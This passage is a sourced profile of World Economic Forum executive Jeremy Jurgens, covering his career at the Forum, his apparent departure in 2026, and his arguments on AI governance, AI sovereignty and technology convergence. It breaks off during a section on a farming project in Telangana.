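# Jeremy Jurgens: his career at the World Economic Forum and his work on technology and AI

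## Who is Jeremy Jurgens, and how did he rise through the World Economic Forum?

Jeremy Jurgens is an executive of the World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based foundation that holds the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He joined the Forum in 1999, held at least six posts and entered its executive body, the Managing Board, in October 2016. He later led its centres for technology policy and cybersecurity. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) lists him as a member of the Managing Board, but a speakers' bureau page, HiCue Speakers' *Jeremy Jurgen*, describes his Forum career in the past tense.

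Most of what is known about Jurgens's career at the Forum comes from short biographies that the Forum wrote, which usually omit years. Some of his posts can be dated from a handful of press interviews and Forum announcements. Others can only be placed before or after other events.

### The Forum and the people who run it

Klaus Schwab, a professor of business policy in Geneva, founded the Forum in 1971. It is a not-for-profit foundation with more than 1,000 staff, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), and besides its headquarters it has offices in New York, San Francisco, Beijing, Mumbai and Tokyo. It brings company heads, ministers, academics and campaigners together at large meetings and in year-round programmes that its centres run. It cannot make laws. Nearly 3,000 people from more than 130 countries attended the Davos meeting in 2026.

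The World Economic Forum's money comes largely from companies. Its financial statements list membership, partnership and registration fees as income, along with donations. The number of partners reached a record 973 in the year to mid-2026, up from 925 a year earlier. Jurgens twice managed the Forum's relations with these paying companies, which put him close to its finances as well as its programme.

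A Board of Trustees heads the World Economic Forum. Half of its members come from business and half from international organisations and civil society, according to an older version of the Forum's governance page, *Leadership and Governance*. Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug company Roche currently co-chair the board. On December 4, 2026, the trustees voted unanimously to offer the position of chair to Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank, who would start in the second half of March 2027, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026).

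The Managing Board answers to the trustees and has what the Forum calls "collective executive responsibility". It is chaired by the president, now Alois Zwinggi, who succeeded Børge Brende, a former Norwegian foreign minister. The World Economic Forum's *Our leadership and governance*, a 2026 page, still lists Zwinggi as interim president, but by September his title no longer included "interim".

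Jurgens sits on the Managing Board, the small group that runs the Forum, or did until very recently. In September 2026 the board consisted of Zwinggi and four Managing Directors, including Jurgens. Eight other Managing Directors were not on the board, so the title that newspapers and conference programmes tend to print after his name does not show whether he is a member.

### Education and early jobs

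Jurgens studied economics and international relations at Claremont McKenna College in California and then took a master's degree in education at Harvard. The World Economic Forum's latest biography of him, *Jeremy Jurgens*, lists Microsoft, the outdoor clothing company Patagonia and the Japanese Ministry of Finance as earlier employers.

Travelindex's *Jeremy Jurgens Appointed to WEF Managing Board* (October 2016), which appeared on a travel-trade site but reads like a Forum press release, has a slightly different list of employers. It leaves out Patagonia and adds National Public Radio, the American public broadcaster. It also gives the only hint about what he did at any of them, saying he worked "in education and technology". Neither text gives job titles or dates for his degrees and jobs. The lists are compatible, since short biographies often leave out an employer, but the 2016 notice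 is the only source for National Public Radio.

### Beijing and the first Summer Davos

The Forum's own texts contain almost nothing about what Jurgens did there in his first years. The 2016 notice mentions "a variety of senior directorships". The earliest dated record of him in a particular post is from September 2007, eight years after he joined, when he gave an interview to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as chief representative of the Forum's Beijing office. The Bangladeshi newspaper The Financial Express carried it as *WEF to work out solutions to China's growth pressure* (2007).

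The office was then new. In February 2006 Zhang Xiaoqiang, a vice-minister at China's state planning agency, told China Daily (2006) that the government had approved it and that it would open by June. He also described an agreement with Schwab for China to host a Forum summit every year. Travelindex credits Jurgens with "establishing" the office, and adds the Forum's own claim that it thereby became the first international foundation to win legal recognition from the Chinese government. The two accounts are compatible if Schwab made the deal and Jurgens built the office it provided for.

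The best description of the job comes from much later. When the World Economic Forum (2022) appointed Liming Chen to head the Beijing office, it said the role was to coordinate everything the Forum does in Greater China. That includes the Annual Meeting of the New Champions, better known as Summer Davos. If the job was similar in 2007, Jurgens's main task was to launch the first of these meetings, which opened in the port city of Dalian on September 6, the day after the dateline on his interview.

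By September 2009, Jurgens had become Senior Director of Global Growth Companies, according to China Daily's *Summer Davos to pinpoint opportunities* (2009). This was a membership community for fast-growing businesses, many in emerging economies, that the Forum expected to become leading multinationals within a decade. Jurgens told the newspaper that the Forum selected them for their business models, leadership and record of growth. That year's meeting, again in Dalian, drew more than 1,300 leaders from almost 90 countries.

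The Forum's account of the order of Jurgens's jobs conflicts with the dated evidence. According to the 2016 notice, he looked after the Global Growth Companies and the Technology Pioneers (a similar community for young technology firms) before he set up the Beijing office. But the Forum established the growth-company community only in 2007–2008, according to its *Annual Report 2007-2008*, and by then Jurgens was already chief representative in China. Either the notice has the order wrong or the jobs overlapped. Overlap is plausible because the first Dalian meeting was also the first gathering of the growth companies, so one person could easily have handled both.

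Xing (2025), in *China offers unique path of growth, says expert*, reports that Jurgens worked in China for three years and visited more than 50 cities and hundreds of leading companies. A stay from about 2006 to 2009 would match the opening of the office and the change of title, though no source gives those years. By January 2017, when the Forum signed a cooperation agreement with the Chinese government, David Aikman was its chief representative for China (World Economic Forum, 2017).

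### What he has said about China

Jurgens has spoken about China in much the same terms for almost two decades. In 2007, China's economy was growing at around ten percent a year, and trade friction and pollution were growing too. He argued that the country could keep to its path by partnering with foreign companies and governments, which the Dalian meeting gave it an occasion to do.

In 2009, Jurgens called China's handling of the financial crisis "very impressive" and said consistent policy-making had let the government carry out its measures quickly and hit its growth target. He recalled that many people had been skeptical when Premier Wen Jiabao announced a target of eight percent at Davos that January. He also made a practical case for the "green economy", which he wanted people to understand as more than solar and wind power. He argued that if energy prices rise slowly over the long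 run, a company that makes its assembly lines more efficient now, or cuts packaging and improves its logistics, gains at every later stage of production.

In the broader version from January 2025, Jurgens told Xing that either China or the United States holds first or second place in almost every frontier technology, and he credited China's position to its talent and forward-looking policy. He added that poorer countries now where China was 15 to 30 years ago need not repeat the industrial path of the 1800s or 1900s, because they can start with newer technology and better policy tools. His only comment on geopolitical tension was that he hoped for a "healthy global ecosystem" in which countries could still cooperate on climate, trade and the governance of new technologies.

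Jurgens gave all three interviews to Chinese state media, two of them on the eve of a meeting that China was hosting for the Forum and the third at Davos. He did not criticise Chinese policy in any of them. An executive whose organisation needs the host government's goodwill every summer has little freedom to criticise it, so the interviews are better evidence of how the Forum presents itself in China than of everything Jurgens thinks about the country. His argument about development is still a serious one, but he did not address its obvious weakness in the interview. China had a vast home market and a state able to steer investment on a huge scale, and most of the countries he had in mind have neither.

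### Running Davos, and the membership

The Forum's biographies list Jurgens as a former head of the Annual Meeting in Davos. A profile in the magazine Worth says he ran both that meeting and the one in China, and was also head of membership. None of these sources says when he ran the meetings or headed membership. Worth describes both jobs as past roles and gives his title as Chief Information and Interaction Officer, so he held them before he took that title, which he had in 2016.

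There is little information on Jurgens's duties as head of membership or as head of the Davos meeting, and no record of what, if anything, he changed in either role. The first job would have involved dealing with the companies whose fees support the Forum, and the second with its largest event.

### Information officer and Strategic Intelligence

In 2016, Jurgens was the Forum's Chief Information and Interaction Officer. The Forum's later biographies shorten this to Chief Information Officer, which normally means the person in charge of an organisation's computer systems. The longer title better fits the 2016 notice's description of his work. He led the Forum's "technology and knowledge activities" and oversaw mobile and collaborative applications that let members follow events and work together between meetings.

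The Forum also credits him as the architect of Strategic Intelligence, its online platform for mapping global issues and the links between them. The 2016 notice does not use that name, but it describes something that sounds very similar, called "hybrid intelligence". Software looks for the most relevant connections among economies, industries and issues. Networks of human experts work alongside the software, and leading thinkers add commentary. A connection might join steelmaking to climate policy, so that someone reading about the industry would also find the regulation about to change it.

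The idea is sensible enough, since executives usually know their own industry well and are more likely to miss a development that starts in another. But the notice doesn't show whether the platform helps with this. It has no details on how the software ranks connections, how often the experts overrule it, or how many people use the result. "Architect" is also the Forum's word, and it leaves unclear how much Jurgens designed himself and how much he commissioned.

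Worth printed a related argument about online courses with its profile of him. The argument was that many people had written about how technology changes education, and even more about how it disrupts business, but fewer had asked how it could help business leaders educate themselves about what is coming. The proposal was to adapt massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join, into structured lessons for executives on combinations of ideas at the edges of their industries. The Forum was about to try this with the Forum Academy, whose first course covered global technology leadership and ran on the edX platform. It hoped to open up the kind of conversation that otherwise happens at Davos.

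The courses and the software appear to have had the same purpose, which Worth's piece and the 2016 notice both describe with the phrase "potentially disruptive opportunities and threats". It is a natural project for someone with a master's in education who had gone into technology. But a course takes learners through material in an order chosen by a teacher, while a map leaves them to find their own way. Worth's piece makes the case only for the course.

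### The Managing Board and two disputed titles

The notice of Jurgens's appointment to the Managing Board is dated October 7, 2016. This is the best-documented date in his career between his time in Beijing and his time at the technology centre. He kept his information post when he joined the board.

The dates of his time as Chief Business Officer are less clear. The Forum's latest biography of him lists the title, but an older one does not, and neither is dated. Murat Sönmez, a former software executive, took the post in August 2014, according to the World Economic Forum (2014), and Mirek Dušek held it by the time of the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025*. Jurgens could have held it before Sönmez or between the two men, but the second looks likelier. According to the older biography, he was responsible for the Forum's member and partner companies, all its industry initiatives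 and its offices in China, India and Japan while already head of the technology centre. These are roughly a business officer's duties. The Forum would then have moved the title to his list of past posts once Dušek had it.

Some accounts also call Jurgens a former Chief Technology Officer of the Forum, but the Forum's own biographies and HiCue Speakers give the title as Chief Information Officer. The Chief Technology Officer in the September 2026 annual report is Stephan Mergenthaler, who had earlier been Head of Strategic Intelligence, the platform that the Forum credits to Jurgens. The mix-up is understandable because Jurgens led the Forum's technology activities in 2016 under a title that is easy to misremember. Unless a dated Forum document shows otherwise, Chief Information Officer is the better-supported title.

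## What did he run as head of the Forum's technology centre, and does he still run it?

Jurgens headed the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, now called the Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation, and oversaw its Centre for Cybersecurity. He very probably no longer runs either. A speakers' bureau says his oversight ended in May 2026, and the Forum's leadership page no longer lists him. But neither he nor the Forum seems to have announced a departure, and some of the Forum's pages still list him as head of both centres.

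"Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's name for the combined effect of AI, robotics, biotechnology and other new technologies on economies and societies. Klaus Schwab used it as the title of a bestselling book. The centre of the same name works on how companies and governments should adopt these technologies and what rules should apply to them.

### The centre and its network

The Forum opened the centre in San Francisco in 2017. The World Economic Forum's *Our Organization* lists four broad areas of work for the centre in 2024–2025: breakthrough innovation, the transformation of industry, preparing countries for what the Forum calls the "Intelligent Age", and technology that benefits people and the planet. The Forum's *Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation* page lists four specific programmes, on robotics and self-driving vehicles, biotechnology, space, and quantum technology.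 AI is not among them because it now has its own centre. According to the same page, the centre works with more than 125 business partners and more than 400 innovators and young technology firms.

Much of the practical work happens in a network of affiliated centres that Jurgens oversaw. It had 24 centres in 18 countries in June 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026). The centres are independent organisations that partner with the Forum. They get access to its experts, guidance and contacts, and can use its brand alongside their own. In return, they commit to working with the Forum and each other and to sharing resources for joint projects.

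A government that wants a centre needs a body to host it and usually some legal basis. In Azerbaijan, the president created the centre by decree in January 2021 and placed it under the Ministry of Economy. In Israel, a 2019 government resolution put the centre inside the Israel Innovation Authority. The host can also be outside government. Imperial College London hosts the new British centre, the University of Pretoria hosts the South African one, and VivaTech, which runs a technology fair in Paris, hosts the French one. The Indian centre, which opened in 2018, is an exception because the Forum itself hosts it. This is probably why the Forum calls the Emirati centre, launched in 2019, the first to join the network.

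Who pays for the centres is less clear. The impact report doesn't give their budgets or state whether they pay the Forum a fee, but it does give funding details for a few projects. The government of Telangana, an Indian state, covered 85% of the cost of a training course in the life sciences. A Swiss-Ukrainian programme supported a database of government technology that the Kyiv centre built. In Malaysia, the centre and a body called Cradle Fund together gave five start-ups about $25,000 each. Host countries and outside donors therefore pay for at least some projects, but the centres' salaries and rent may be funded differently.

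Fifteen of the network's 24 centres opened in 2024 or later, including five in January 2026. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have three each. None is in the United States or China, the two countries that Jurgens described to Xing as leading in almost every frontier technology, so the network mostly serves countries that want to catch up or specialise. The term "national centre" no longer fits all of them. Medellín in Colombia has a centre for the city, and several newer centres cover a single subject, such as space (Saudi Arabia) or digital government (Berlin and Kyiv).

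Under this model, a centre can test a policy that the Forum has drafted. For example, the Saudi centre ran the first national pilot of the Forum's *Quantum Economy Blueprint*, which is for governments preparing for quantum technologies. The centre set up a steering committee and held workshops with officials, companies, academics and cybersecurity specialists. It then published the pilot's main product, a national framework document with policy recommendations.

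Other projects deliver training or a public service. Azerbaijan's centre offered more than 13,000 online courses from Coursera, and 52,500 people enrolled. They signed up for courses 243,000 times and finished them 86,000 times, a completion rate of about 35%. That is respectable for free-standing online courses, which most people drop out of, but it doesn't show how many found better work afterwards. Telangana's course had closer ties to employers. It accepted 140 of 1,500 applicants, and companies made 105 offers of internships or jobs.

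### One centre's work: sick leave in Serbia

The government's Office for Information Technologies and eGovernment hosts Serbia's centre, which launched in 2022. The centre's main project in the latest impact report is one of the larger ones, a system called eSickLeave that replaced the paper forms for sick leave.

Under the old procedure, people who fell ill had to carry documents between their doctor, their employer and the state health insurance fund. This delayed their sick pay and cost employers money, and the authorities had little oversight of the process. Fixing it required both software and a law requiring doctors, employers and the fund to exchange the data electronically.

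The centre coordinated the whole reform, according to the World Economic Forum. The law, the detailed regulations and the software were developed in parallel so that they could fit together. The centre involved more than 500 people in public discussions of the law and used comments from employers, public institutions and civil society in the final version. Before the system became compulsory, it then held information days around the country for more than 3,000 participants, including health workers and IT companies. Employers now get the information through the government's online portal.

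Employers save an estimated 750 million to 1.8 billion dinars a year, or about $7.5 million to $18 million. With just over 150,000 cases a year, that comes to roughly $50 to $120 per case. The impact report doesn't explain how the lower or upper estimate of the saving was calculated. The system is said to handle 1.4 to 1.7 million days of sick leave a year, or only 9 to 11 days per case, yet the same passage describes the leave as typically longer than 30 days. Both could be true if the total counts only part of each absence, such as the days after the thirtieth.

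Even so, this looks like a useful reform, and the coordination was probably the hard part. It is less clear what membership of the network added. The host office is in charge of digital government and might well have done the same project without partnering with the Forum. The case study doesn't mention any contribution from the Forum's own staff.

### Who shared the lead with him

The Forum's biographies of Jurgens don't give the date he took over the technology centre or the name of the person he replaced. They show that he was its head by about the beginning of 2025, and he may already have held the post for several years.

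Jurgens shared the job for part of that time. The World Economic Forum's *Sebastian Buckup* page describes Buckup as a former co-head of the centre who oversaw its network of affiliated centres, its innovator communities and its "Deep Tech" units. Jurgens's biography lists the first two among his own responsibilities. Buckup probably managed them directly while Jurgens had overall responsibility, since Jurgens sat on the Managing Board and Buckup on the more junior Executive Committee. Buckup had left the role by the Forum's 2024–2025 annual report, which lists him as Managing Director for nature and climate.

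Jurgens was also the Managing Director responsible for the cybersecurity centre, but Akshay Joshi was its head. In 2024–2025 the centre brought more than 150 experts to its annual meeting and ran training exercises with Interpol in Bangkok and Panama City on disrupting criminal networks, according to the World Economic Forum. It also studied the security risks of adopting AI with the University of Oxford. In January 2025 it helped to launch a Centre for Cyber Economics in Riyadh as a member of the technology network, which connected the two parts of Jurgens's portfolio.

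Jurgens supervised the people who oversaw these centres' projects, and the affiliated centres were independent, so he can't be credited personally with every project they carried out.

### How his job became narrower

Jurgens once had a much wider job, which covered the paying companies, the industry initiatives and three Asian offices as well as the two centres. His older World Economic Forum biography includes those extra duties, but a later one lists only the two centres, the network, emerging technologies and the communities of innovators and young technology firms.

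The change probably came in 2025. The *WEF AM24 Analyst Directory*, the World Economic Forum's list of spokespeople for the January 2024 Davos meeting, gives Jurgens's expertise as technology trends, AI, industry and business. Mirek Dušek's entry lists geopolitics, the meeting's programme, and Europe and Eurasia, but not business. The older biography of Jurgens was still online around the start of 2025, judging by the articles listed beneath it. But the Forum's 2024–2025 annual report, published after mid-August 2025, lists Dušek as Chief Business Officer and gives Jurgens only the two centres. Gim Huay Neo, another Managing Board member, has "Asia Strategy", which may include some of Jurgens's earlier work with the Asian offices.

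The Forum is slow to update its biographies, so these dates are approximate, and Dušek could have taken over the business side some months earlier. The Forum has not explained the change, which might have been a demotion or a way to give a growing technology programme a full-time head.

The same annual report lists Stephan Mergenthaler as Chief Technology Officer and Head of Artificial Intelligence, and Cathy Li as Head of AI, Data and Metaverse. Jurgens continued to speak and write about AI, but by the second half of 2025 his title did not put him in charge of the Forum's AI work.

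The technology centre was still called the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in the 2024–2025 annual report, but staff appear under its new name in the June 2026 impact report, so the Forum renamed it between the two. Jurgens's World Economic Forum author page also has the new name. The network of affiliated centres still uses the old name, which is confusing, especially as one of its new members, in Abu Dhabi, is called the Centre for Frontier Technologies.

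Jurgens's biographies mention no outside boards or advisory councils, and no such role can be confirmed from the organisations themselves. The Forum does include such roles in some biographies, and lists four for Alois Zwinggi, the president.

### Has he left the Forum?

HiCue Speakers, the bureau that offers Jurgens for paid talks, gives the clearest statement. On its Spanish page, it describes him as a former Managing Director with 27 years at the Forum, which fits a career that began in 1999, and says his oversight of the network ended in May 2026. A bureau normally gets such details from the speaker, and it would not add "former" to a client's title by accident, since a current title would probably sell better. But the page misspells his surname as "Jurgen", so nobody seems to have checked it very carefully.

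The network's impact report, published the following month, fits that date. Its foreword is by Maroun Kairouz, a Managing Director who was previously responsible for the Forum's work on regions, trade and geopolitics, and Manju George, who is in charge of the network's strategy. Jurgens appears only in the list of contributors, as "Managing Director", while almost everyone else there is listed with a unit or programme. The credit doesn't prove that he was still in office in June, since the report covers work up to December 2025 and he could have contributed earlier.

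The main evidence against a May departure is the World Economic Forum's annual report of September 1, 2026, which lists Jurgens as one of four Managing Directors on the Managing Board. The list doesn't settle the matter, because it was out of date in at least one respect when it was published. It includes Thomas Buberl, head of the insurer Axa, as a trustee, although Swissinfo's *Axa CEO Thomas Buberl leaves WEF board* reported that he had left in August. The report's financial statements end on June 30, and whoever compiled the list of leaders may have used a similar date. Even a list from then would be hard to reconcile with a May departure, unless Jurgens gave up his duties in May and kept his title for some months.

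The World Economic Forum's *私たちのリーダーシップとガバナンス*, the Japanese edition of its leadership page, names ten Managing Directors, and Jurgens is not one of them. The page also omits Buberl, so its information is newer than the annual report's. According to its last line, only two Managing Directors, Dušek and Neo, also sit on the Managing Board. Saadia Zahidi, the fourth Managing Director on the board in the September report, is missing as well.

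The author page is weak evidence of whether Jurgens still runs the centre. It still describes him in the present tense as head of both centres, but organisations often leave old author biographies online for years. One copy of the World Economic Forum's Japanese version of the page prints "Managing Director" under his name and another doesn't, which could reflect his departure or just a change in the layout.

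Jurgens most likely gave up the technology and cybersecurity work in May 2026 and has since left the Managing Board. He may have remained an employee for a while in between, which would explain most of the contradictions. His reasons are unknown. No new post has come to light, apart from the speaking engagements that HiCue offers.

He would have left during a turbulent period for the Forum's leadership. Schwab departed in April 2025. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé, became interim chair of the trustees and resigned that August. Three days after his resignation took effect, the board elected Larry Fink and André Hoffmann as co-chairs. Børge Brende stepped down as president in early 2026, and the trustees promised to search for a permanent successor, according to the World Economic Forum's *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink*. Zwinggi, who began as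 interim president, now holds the post permanently. Fink, Hoffmann and Zwinggi's *Preface* to the September annual report mentions a review of the Forum's governance structures. The co-chairs will stay until Lagarde can take over after leaving the European Central Bank in February 2027, according to Morningstar's *World Economic Forum Offers Chair Job to Christine Lagarde* (2026). No source connects any of this with Jurgens's departure.

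### Who does the work now

Most of the people who now lead the work that Jurgens did or oversaw were already at the Forum in senior jobs.

| Area | In 2024–2025 | Latest information, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology centre | Jurgens | No head named |
| Network of affiliated centres | Jurgens, with Buckup in charge of it while co-head | Kairouz and George signed its June report |
| Cybersecurity | Joshi, under Jurgens | Joshi |
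| AI | Mergenthaler and Li | Li, as head of the Centre for AI Excellence |
| Member and partner companies | Dušek, as Chief Business Officer | Dušek is still a Managing Director, but the lists no longer give his area |

Leadership has changed least in cybersecurity. Joshi was running the cybersecurity centre before Jurgens left, and he signed the World Economic Forum's *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news* (2026) as its head in mid-September. Mergenthaler's title no longer includes "Head of Artificial Intelligence".

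The World Economic Forum's September list does not show who runs the technology centre. It includes heads for AI, cybersecurity, health, energy and urban transformation, but none for frontier technologies. Kairouz is the most likely candidate because he signed the network's foreword, but he may have taken over only the network.

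## What has he done and argued on AI?

Jurgens helped launch the Forum's main AI programme in 2023, although Cathy Li ran it. His most distinctive contribution since then is an April 2026 article arguing that countries waste money when they try to build all of their own AI technology. He has also promoted a farming project in India, claiming that it doubled incomes, though nobody seems to have checked this independently. He has said little about whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

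### The AI Governance Alliance

The Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT made generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content) widely known. The alliance grew out of a conference that April, which also led to guidelines called the Presidio Recommendations. In its announcement, the World Economic Forum (2023) promised practical recommendations on safe systems, the use of AI in business and society, and regulation.

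The Forum had earlier launched a similar initiative, the Global AI Action Alliance, which started with more than 100 organisations, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*. Its steering committee included the head of IBM, the general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation, and UNESCO. A charitable foundation funded the alliance with a $500,000 grant.

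The newer alliance is larger, with 603 members from more than 500 organisations, including companies, governments, universities and civil society groups, according to the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*. The page doesn't break down the membership by type. IBM and the consulting firm Accenture were the AI Governance Alliance's "knowledge partners", according to the Technical University of Munich's notice *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*.

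The alliance began publishing in January 2024 with a series of briefing papers. It followed these with longer reports on regulating generative AI, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and on energy use. Its emphasis has since moved from rules to adoption. Judging by their titles, five of its seven reports from the first half of 2026 are about how companies or economies can use AI, and the other two are about sovereignty. The Forum has also replaced "Governance" in the alliance's name with "Global".

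Jurgens spoke for the Forum when the alliance started, and again that November at its San Francisco summit, which drew more than 200 people. At the summit he said the industry had to deal with "existing and novel risks" while pursuing the opportunities, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023). Press offices often draft remarks like these, so the remarks are weak evidence of his own views.

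Li had the more direct role in the alliance. According to her World Economic Forum biography, she was "spearheading" it while deputy head of the technology centre, where Jurgens was her superior. The byline of an article they published together in June 2023 already links him to the centre, which suggests he was in charge of it well before 2025. He would have had a say in the alliance's plans, but there is no sign that he led its working groups or wrote its reports. Li now heads the Centre for AI Excellence, which runs the alliance.

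### Writing the rules with companies

*We must come together to ensure an AI future* (Li and Jurgens, 2023) is Jurgens's fullest statement on AI governance. The United Nations, the G7 and other international bodies had already proposed AI principles, and individual countries were considering everything from industry self-regulation to formal rules. Li and Jurgens called these efforts promising but insufficient, because generative AI was moving so fast and reaching so widely that governments and companies had to work on it together. Companies would contribute knowledge of the systems, governments the power to make rules, and civil society groups social goals.

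They wanted shared definitions, standard tests and better ways to trace how developers build and use a system. They also supported regulation specific to generative AI, but they didn't propose a particular rule or explain who should enforce one or what should happen when a company and a regulator disagree. How to settle such disagreements matters most when safety costs money, but a body that works by consensus can avoid the question for a long time.

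The obvious objection is that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) makes a similar argument, warning that firms selling "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models to governments may end up defining what sovereignty means. The same concern applies to a term like "responsible AI", although the paper is not about the Forum. Companies provide most of the Forum's income. All four outside endorsements in the alliance's launch announcement came from executives at Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, and IBM was also a knowledge partner. A company in that position can sincerely argue for a standard that it already meets but its smaller rivals do not.

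The Forum's case for including companies is older than this criticism and doesn't answer it directly. The Forum argues that nobody can govern the technology well without the people who build it, and that an open forum is better than decisions made privately in Silicon Valley. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, made the second point at the launch. Both points are reasonable, but they are better reasons for consulting companies than for letting them help write the guidance. To judge how much influence the companies had, an outsider would need to know who drafted each report and which changes the members asked for.

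### "The myth of AI sovereignty"

Jurgens published *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) in the magazine Foreign Policy and then on the Forum's website. AI sovereignty is a country's aim to control the chips, data, models and skills that its AI depends on. He criticizes the most ambitious version, in which a country tries to own everything from chip factories to finished models. He estimates that governments will spend more than $1 trillion on this by 2030.

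His argument starts with how specialised the chip supply chain is. The most advanced chips require machines that etch circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which cost about $380 million each, and it depends on two suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung dominate chip manufacturing, Nvidia dominates AI processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory. A country seeking self-sufficiency would have to reproduce this whole supply chain.

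It would also have to catch up with companies that keep improving together. A better machine from ASML makes a new chip design possible, the chip allows a different kind of AI model, and the model creates demand for faster memory. By the time a newcomer has copied one of these steps, the others have advanced. Much of the skill also comes from years of running the factories, so a government can't buy it quickly.

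Jurgens's opening example is Arizona, where TSMC is building chip plants. He says the United States is spending nearly $12 billion to replicate Taiwanese production there, and that the chips will still be a generation behind Taiwan's when all the plants are running. He doesn't explain the $12 billion figure, which may be only the public contribution, since private investment is far larger. Taiwanese companies committed in January 2026 to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and TSMC has expanded its Arizona plans several times, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

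The example is weaker than it looks because Jurgens judges the plants by whether they match the newest technology, even though he accepts that they make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. If a war or blockade stopped exports from Taiwan, a factory one generation behind would be extremely valuable. The plants are a form of insurance, so the fair question is whether they cost too much.

China is better evidence for his view. It has pursued technological self-sufficiency since 2006 and has spent $150 billion, by his figure, partly on trying to copy the Dutch machines, but its firms are still several generations behind in that technology. Jurgens argues that if China can't become self-sufficient with all its capital and its huge home market, a medium-sized country has no chance. He made this argument in an American magazine. It is blunter than the praise of China's technology policy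 he gave Xing for Chinese state media in January 2025, but compatible with it.

He concludes that countries should try to become indispensable instead of independent. The Netherlands doesn't train leading AI models but has great influence because everyone needs ASML. Other countries could specialise too. For example, the Gulf states could supply cheap energy for data centres, and Singapore could develop language models for Southeast Asia.

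Some of his examples support the opposite case almost as well. He praises Japan for setting up Rapidus, a government-backed consortium developing advanced chip factories, but a few paragraphs earlier he warns that a new European factory "begins at zero". Japan has relevant experience in precision manufacturing and specialty chemicals, but so does Europe, as ASML and Zeiss show. He also approves of Falcon, a language model from the United Arab Emirates, though many people would call a home-grown model a clear case of AI sovereignty. He ultimately defends choosing a few things to control, which is close to what many supporters of sovereignty want.

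### The case for AI sovereignty

The best argument against the article came two months later. According to *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, an investor's essay from Air Street Press, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to switch off its most capable model, Fable, for all foreign nationals. Aidan Gomez (2026) argued in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* that the sudden restriction had exposed how dangerously countries depend on a few big technology companies. The problem is real, although Gomez runs one of their smaller competitors and would gain customers if governments agreed with him.

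Jurgens compares a country that builds its own AI technology to a cook who insists on forging the pans. He suggests buying from the best makers and concentrating on the cooking. But a pan keeps working after the cook buys it, while an AI model that runs on a foreign company's computers can be cut off within a day, immediately disrupting any hospital or tax office that relies on it. A country that supplies something others need could threaten to withhold it in response, but this defence is slow. If the Dutch threatened to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, the threat would take months to have much effect, and most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

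Poorer countries have a related worry, that a few wealthy nations will capture AI's benefits. Indian leaders at an AI summit in New Delhi were more concerned about this than about AI becoming too powerful, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*. They wanted assured access, which a country can't get just by being good at something else.

None of this requires owning the whole supply chain. A government could keep a model it can run on computers at home, even if the chips came from Taiwan and the model was somewhat worse than the best American one. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also treats the issue as a balance between autonomy and interdependence. The Forum has moved in this direction. A month after Jurgens's article appeared on its website, the alliance published a report on "digital embassies",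 which are data centres in one country that operate under another country's law.

The risks of delay also support Jurgens's argument. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that countries slow to use AI will lose influence both abroad and at home. A government that waited for domestic chips before modernising its services could end up weaker than one that bought foreign technology now. Jurgens is therefore convincing about chip factories, which take many years to build and may never catch up, but much less so about access to models, where a modest backup would give a country a good deal of protection.

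### Technologies in combination

His account of chipmaking, in which each improvement makes another possible, is an example of his broader view of how technology advances. In "Rhythms of innovation", an article listed on his World Economic Forum author page, Jurgens argues that this happens through "convergence, combination, and compounding": different technologies merge into hybrids, whole systems become linked, and each advance then speeds up the next.

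The Forum developed this into a framework in 2025. According to its full report, researchers looked for useful ways to combine 238 components from eight fields, including AI, robotics, quantum technology and engineering biology, and identified 23 patterns. AI has a special place because it makes many of the other combinations commercially viable. In a press release carried by Scoop, *World Economic Forum Unveils Framework Highlighting Transformative Technology Convergences Across Key Industries*, Jurgens recommended the framework to business leaders as a clear model for what was coming.

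He returned to the subject in April 2026, when he, Li and the chief executive of the consulting firm Capgemini signed the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026). They were more cautious about timing, writing that combining technologies takes long commitment and doesn't follow a predictable schedule.

The general idea is probably right, but the framework is poor evidence for it. The researchers selected combinations that already had established uses and recent breakthroughs. That is a sensible way to find promising examples, but it leaves out combinations that failed, so a company can't use the list to estimate its chances of success.

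### The chilli farmers of Telangana

The best-documented combination of this kind that Jurgens has promoted is Saagu Baagu ("agricultural advancement"), a project for small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana. Its pilot enrolled about 7,000 chilli growers in one district. The Forum's Indian centre helped design the project and bring the partners together. The state government led it, the Gates Foundation funded it, and a non-profit called Digital Green ran it with three start-ups.

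The farmers got tools for different stages of the season. A WhatsApp chatbot sent them advice matched to the age of their crop. A soil test gave results in 20 minutes, while a laboratory had taken more than 20 days. After the harvest, a machine graded the chillies, so the price depended less on a trader's visual judgment, and an online marketplace connected the farmers with more buyers. The tools complement each other because a quality certificate is worth more to a farmer who can show it to several buyers.

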